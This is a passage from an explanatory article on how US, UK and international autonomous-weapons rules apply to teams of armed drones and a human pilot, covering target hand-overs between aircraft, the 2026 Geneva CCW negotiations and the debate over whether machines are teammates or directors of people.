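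In the patrol, the pilot selects every target, so A and B would count as semi-autonomous and need no senior review. This exemption covers only weapons that have no autonomous mode, so they would lose it if designers added a mode in which A could choose its own targets after losing contact. The 2023 directive drops the 2012 version's separate rule for lost links, but its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon has much the same effect. The 2023 version also lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure that designers must prepare for.

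The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms, so an unarmed scout that finds targets for an armed partner might escape its testing rules unless officials treat the pair as one weapon system, even though the scout's mistake could send a missile to the wrong boat. A weapon that has passed senior review needs another review only if a change to its algorithms, missions or targets takes it outside the earlier approval. If a company updates a weapon's learned policy every night, someone has to decide each morning whether the change is large enough to require a new review.

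The Pentagon's directives website has the January 2023 version. Just Security argued for updating the directive's definitions but not for an overhaul.

The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, describes three policy wordings among Australia's coalition partners, all based on the same law. Britain's Ministry of Defence, in its 2022 policy *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This may mean real-time supervision or limits that people set before the mission. Like the American standard, the British one can fit many weapons but sets no minimum for human involvement. An American drone under a British pilot would need a more specific rule that both countries had accepted.

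### When one aircraft passes a target to another

Suppose the pilot studies A's data on the group of small boats in the south and approves an attack by A on one hostile boat. A then calculates that B is better placed to fire and passes the target to B, whose radar cannot tell the boats apart. The software that assigns tasks treats this as a routine improvement to the plan, but to the pilot it may be a different attack from the one they approved.

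Directive 3000.09 does not mention such a hand-over. It defines a semi-autonomous weapon by whether an operator selected the target, not by which aircraft fires, so B could attack the same boat without becoming an autonomous weapon. But the attack must also fit the operator's intentions. A reasonable rule is that the approval stays valid only if the change of aircraft gives the pilot no new reason to refuse.

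| What must stay the same | How a hand-over could change it | What B needs |
|---|---|---|
| The target | B attacks a neighbouring boat | A sensor that can confirm which boat the pilot meant |
| The expected harm | B's warhead is larger, or a ferry lies behind the boat from B's side | A limit on harm in the approval, and a current picture of the surroundings |
| The time and place | The boat leaves the area, or the approval expires | The limits, and an accurate clock and position |
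| The reason for the attack | The crew surrenders or the boat turns out to be harmless | A recent observation |
| The rules | B belongs to an ally with stricter rules | Its own force's permission |

In this case, B fails the first condition. If the boat moves at 15 metres per second and A's last report is 20 seconds old, the boat could be anywhere within 300 metres of the reported position. Several boats may be within that distance, and B's radar cannot show which one the pilot approved. A could solve this by continuing to track the boat and guiding B's missile, but B would then depend on the link between them until impact.

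The harm can change even if B finds the right boat. Suppose fragments from A's missile are dangerous within 20 metres and those from B's within 60. B's dangerous area is nine times as large, and a fishing boat 40 metres from the target would be inside it. The pilot judged the risk to bystanders acceptable for A's missile, so that judgement does not apply to B's.

A hand-over from aircraft A to aircraft B must also leave only one of them with permission to fire. If A keeps its permission until B confirms, both could fire if the confirmation is lost. A should therefore normally give up its permission before sending the hand-over message, even though neither aircraft will fire if that message is lost. The pilot also has to know which aircraft has permission, because if they send a cancellation to A after B has taken over, B may fire before A can forward it.

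Pilots can avoid much of this uncertainty by approving more than one aircraft in advance. An approval could name the boat, the aircraft that may attack it, the largest acceptable warhead and the latest time of impact. A and B could then decide which of them attacks within those limits, even if the pilot's link failed. An attack outside the limits would need a new approval and would not go ahead if the pilot could not be reached. The same limits should apply if B passes the target to a third aircraft, so that a series of small changes cannot add up to an attack the pilot would have refused.

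A pilot could also approve a group of boats and let A and B divide them. The directive allows this for a semi-autonomous weapon if the operator selects a "specific target group", such as a particular flotilla, rather than a general class, such as every boat of a certain model. So if another boat of the same model joined the flotilla after the approval, A and B would have to ask the pilot about it.

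Responsibility for a mistake depends on what each person knew and decided. If A and B could pass targets to each other without the pilot's knowledge, the pilot made no decision about B. Anyone who permitted this without telling pilots, or certified B to accept targets it could not recognise, would bear more responsibility. A pilot who knew B's radar was weak and approved both aircraft anyway would share the responsibility. The directive requires everyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon to take appropriate care and obey the law of war, but it does not divide responsibility among them. An armed force could reduce disputes by recording who allowed hand-overs, under what conditions, and who approved each attack.

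### The elements agreed in Geneva

International rules would apply to allied teams whose national policies differ. States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the treaty has separate protocols for weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so a single country can block a proposal that all the others accept, as Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) points out.

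In 2023, the parties asked a group of government experts to formulate the elements of a possible agreement without deciding whether it would be binding. The group met for 30 days over three years and adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarised the elements at a preparatory meeting the following week, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. They include:

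- a description of what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon system
- confirmation that international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war, applies to these weapons
- a requirement for control and human judgement, so that their use complies with that law
- measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, which depend on people being able to understand its use and likely effects
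- measures on responsibility and accountability

Italy noted that people may exercise judgement and control directly or indirectly. A person might therefore exercise control through a mission order instead of approving each attack.

How autonomous weapons are described could also affect teams. The GGE on LAWS's draft *Rolling text* (December 2025) described an autonomous weapon system as one or more weapons and other technical parts that work as a unit and can find, choose and attack a target by themselves. Under this wording, a scout that selects a target and a partner that attacks it could together form one autonomous weapon, even if neither could do all three tasks alone. The experts changed parts of the draft before adopting it, so this reading may not apply to the final description.

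Several states were unhappy with what the experts had left out. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Panama regretted the lack of practical guidance on how to apply human judgement and control. France listed subjects that needed more work, including legal reviews of modified weapons, ways to put accountability into practice, and limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters. Such limits would be directly relevant to the hand-over case if the approved aircraft counts as a mission parameter, because A and B would then have changed such a parameter between themselves.

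States could also agree on the wording but understand it differently. In another United Nations transcript, Türkiye agreed to join the consensus only on a stated understanding of what the elements meant.

### The arguments for and against a binding treaty

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) bases its case for human control on both law and ethics. It argues that people who cannot predict or limit a weapon's effects will have difficulty obeying the rules that protect civilians. *Preserving human control over the use of force* records that the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, also wants people to keep control of life-and-death decisions in every context. The ICRC would prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly. It would restrict others to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, which are military whatever their current use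 (ICRC, 2026). An autonomous weapon could then not target a civilian lorry for appearing to carry ammunition, a judgement that depends much more on context.

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 300 organisations, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control, and to regulate other autonomous weapons. Its main concern, which it raised in a joint warning with Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch, is that these weapons could become established in military practice before states agree on limits. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) lists further dangers, including algorithmic bias and the loss of accountability for unlawful killings. The three organisations wanted a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol.

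Austria wanted binding rules to provide legal clarity in place of many different national approaches, and said that more discussion without a mandate to negotiate would not settle the open questions. Switzerland also wanted a binding instrument but was willing to combine it with political commitments. South Africa wanted to negotiate binding rules within the CCW so that states with different military capabilities would all take part.

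Russia argued that existing law fully applies to weapons with artificial intelligence and that it saw no convincing reason for additional restrictions. It also claimed that autonomous weapons could reduce harm. Russia considered human control important but said each state should decide how to exercise it. India was open to further structured discussion. It warned against stigmatising new technology and asked that any rules take account of states' different security situations.

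The United States praised the elements but wanted experts to explain in more detail how existing law applies and when states should review modified weapons. It proposed several years of further work, specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. China supported the continued development of rules and a mandate that everyone could accept.

Existing law prohibits attacks on civilians, whatever weapon a force uses. It does not specify how long an approval lasts or whether another aircraft may act on it, which supports the case for more detailed rules. But a binding treaty might not settle these points either. If it required only "appropriate" control, it would leave nearly as much to each state's judgment as the American directive leaves to that of American officials.

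Many teams of machines and people could also fall outside a treaty on autonomous weapons. If the pilot selects each target, as in the patrol, the machines do not select and engage targets without human intervention. The treaty would become relevant if the pilot approved a type of target within an area, or if A and B could substitute one target for another.

### Two more years without a promise of a treaty

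The CCW parties held their Review Conference in Geneva in November 2026. About 100 states wanted binding rules, and halfway through the week the Stop Killer Robots campaign counted 98 in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. In August, the campaign had counted over 70 states that were ready to negotiate from the experts' text (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). The difference between the two figures does not cleanly measure growth, because a state can support binding rules without accepting that text as the basis.

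Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed negotiating a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). Head Topics' *UN states agree to develop rules on lethal autonomous weapons* reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules. Russia's objections to the rules of procedure also forced some formal meetings to be cancelled. Delegates spent hours on a handful of words and finished shortly before 5 a.m. on Saturday, 21 November.

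The group of experts was given another two years. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the group may develop an instrument and recommend whether that instrument should become a binding protocol. The agreement itself creates no new restrictions on weapons.

Accounts of the mandate agree that the parties did not commit themselves to negotiating a binding treaty, but they use different verbs for what the mandate covers. The conference president, Julien Thöni, said that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, described it as a mandate "to elaborate within two years", and Thöni also spoke of the "elaboration" of an instrument. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces the Swiss foreign ministry's announcement, which uses "begin drafting". Yeni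 Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* uses "develop", which may be a translation of *élaborer*, since the report relies on the French-language broadcaster RTS.

Nakamitsu called the result a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible, although the UN secretary-general had wanted one by the end of 2026. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down" and said that delay endangered civilians.

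The states that want a treaty could negotiate it outside the CCW. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee supported a resolution calling for negotiations, according to the Red Cross. The General Assembly decides by vote, so one opponent could not block the process there. But a treaty binds only the states that join it, and Russia, India and South Korea want the work to stay in the CCW. Supporters therefore have to choose between a strict treaty that major military powers may not join and a weaker one that those powers might accept.

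### Whether a machine can be a teammate

The wording of military doctrine can also affect oversight. People who favour the word "teammate" argue that teamwork requires delegation, since a pilot who has to approve every turn a second aircraft makes gains little from it. In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player"* (2004), Klein, Woods and colleagues set demanding requirements for a machine on a team: it should be predictable, accept direction and make its condition and intentions clear to its partners.

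Critics object that the word can make a machine seem to share responsibility. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, in *Human-Centered AI* (2022), prefers to treat such systems as powerful tools, because people and organisations remain responsible for what the systems do. After a mistaken attack, a pilot who thinks of B as a weapon will expect questions about how they used it, but may be tempted to blame B if they think of it as a colleague.

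Commanders can delegate a task to a machine and remain responsible for it, as they already do when they let an autopilot hold a course. Armed forces can call people and machines a team when they divide the work between them, provided that their orders name a person who answers for each decision to use force. To test whether the word "team" makes operators less careful, an experiment could give two groups the same machine under different names and count the errors each group catches.

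In *Centaur Warfighting* (2016), Paul Scharre compared human-machine teams to the half-human, half-horse centaur, a name that came from chess, where people and programs played as partners. He argued that armed forces should combine the strengths of people and machines instead of choosing between them. A person could operate the weapon where the machine lacked the ability, make moral judgements, and act as a fail-safe when the machine went wrong.

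Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke replied in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs* (2023) that machines may instead come to direct people. They compare such a team to a minotaur, which has a bull's head on a human body, with the machine as the head. They expect software to become better than people at planning and prediction before robots can replace soldiers in difficult terrain. An army that let software direct its soldiers might then win more often, and other armies would feel pressure to copy it.

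In a milder case, the pilot's fighter could take part in the same task auction as A and B, and the software could assign the pilot to the northern post. The U.S. Air Force's 2019 study of autonomy listed supervisor among the roles a machine might fill.

A pilot's right to refuse the software's assignments may have little effect in practice, even if it means that they are not commands. A pilot will seldom refuse software that is nearly always right, and may have no time to work out why it is wrong. Even if people still choose the goals, a plan can contain moral choices that its goal does not settle. For example, if the goal is to protect a ship at the lowest loss, the software might send the pilot ahead as a decoy because it gave too little weight to the pilot's life.

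Commanders could respond with a rule like the one for weapons. The software could assign routine tasks to people, but only a human commander could approve a plan that exposed someone to much greater danger. That commander would need to see the danger and the alternatives, and have enough time to compare them. The rule would sometimes make the team slower than an enemy whose software gives orders directly, the pressure Sparrow and Henschke describe.
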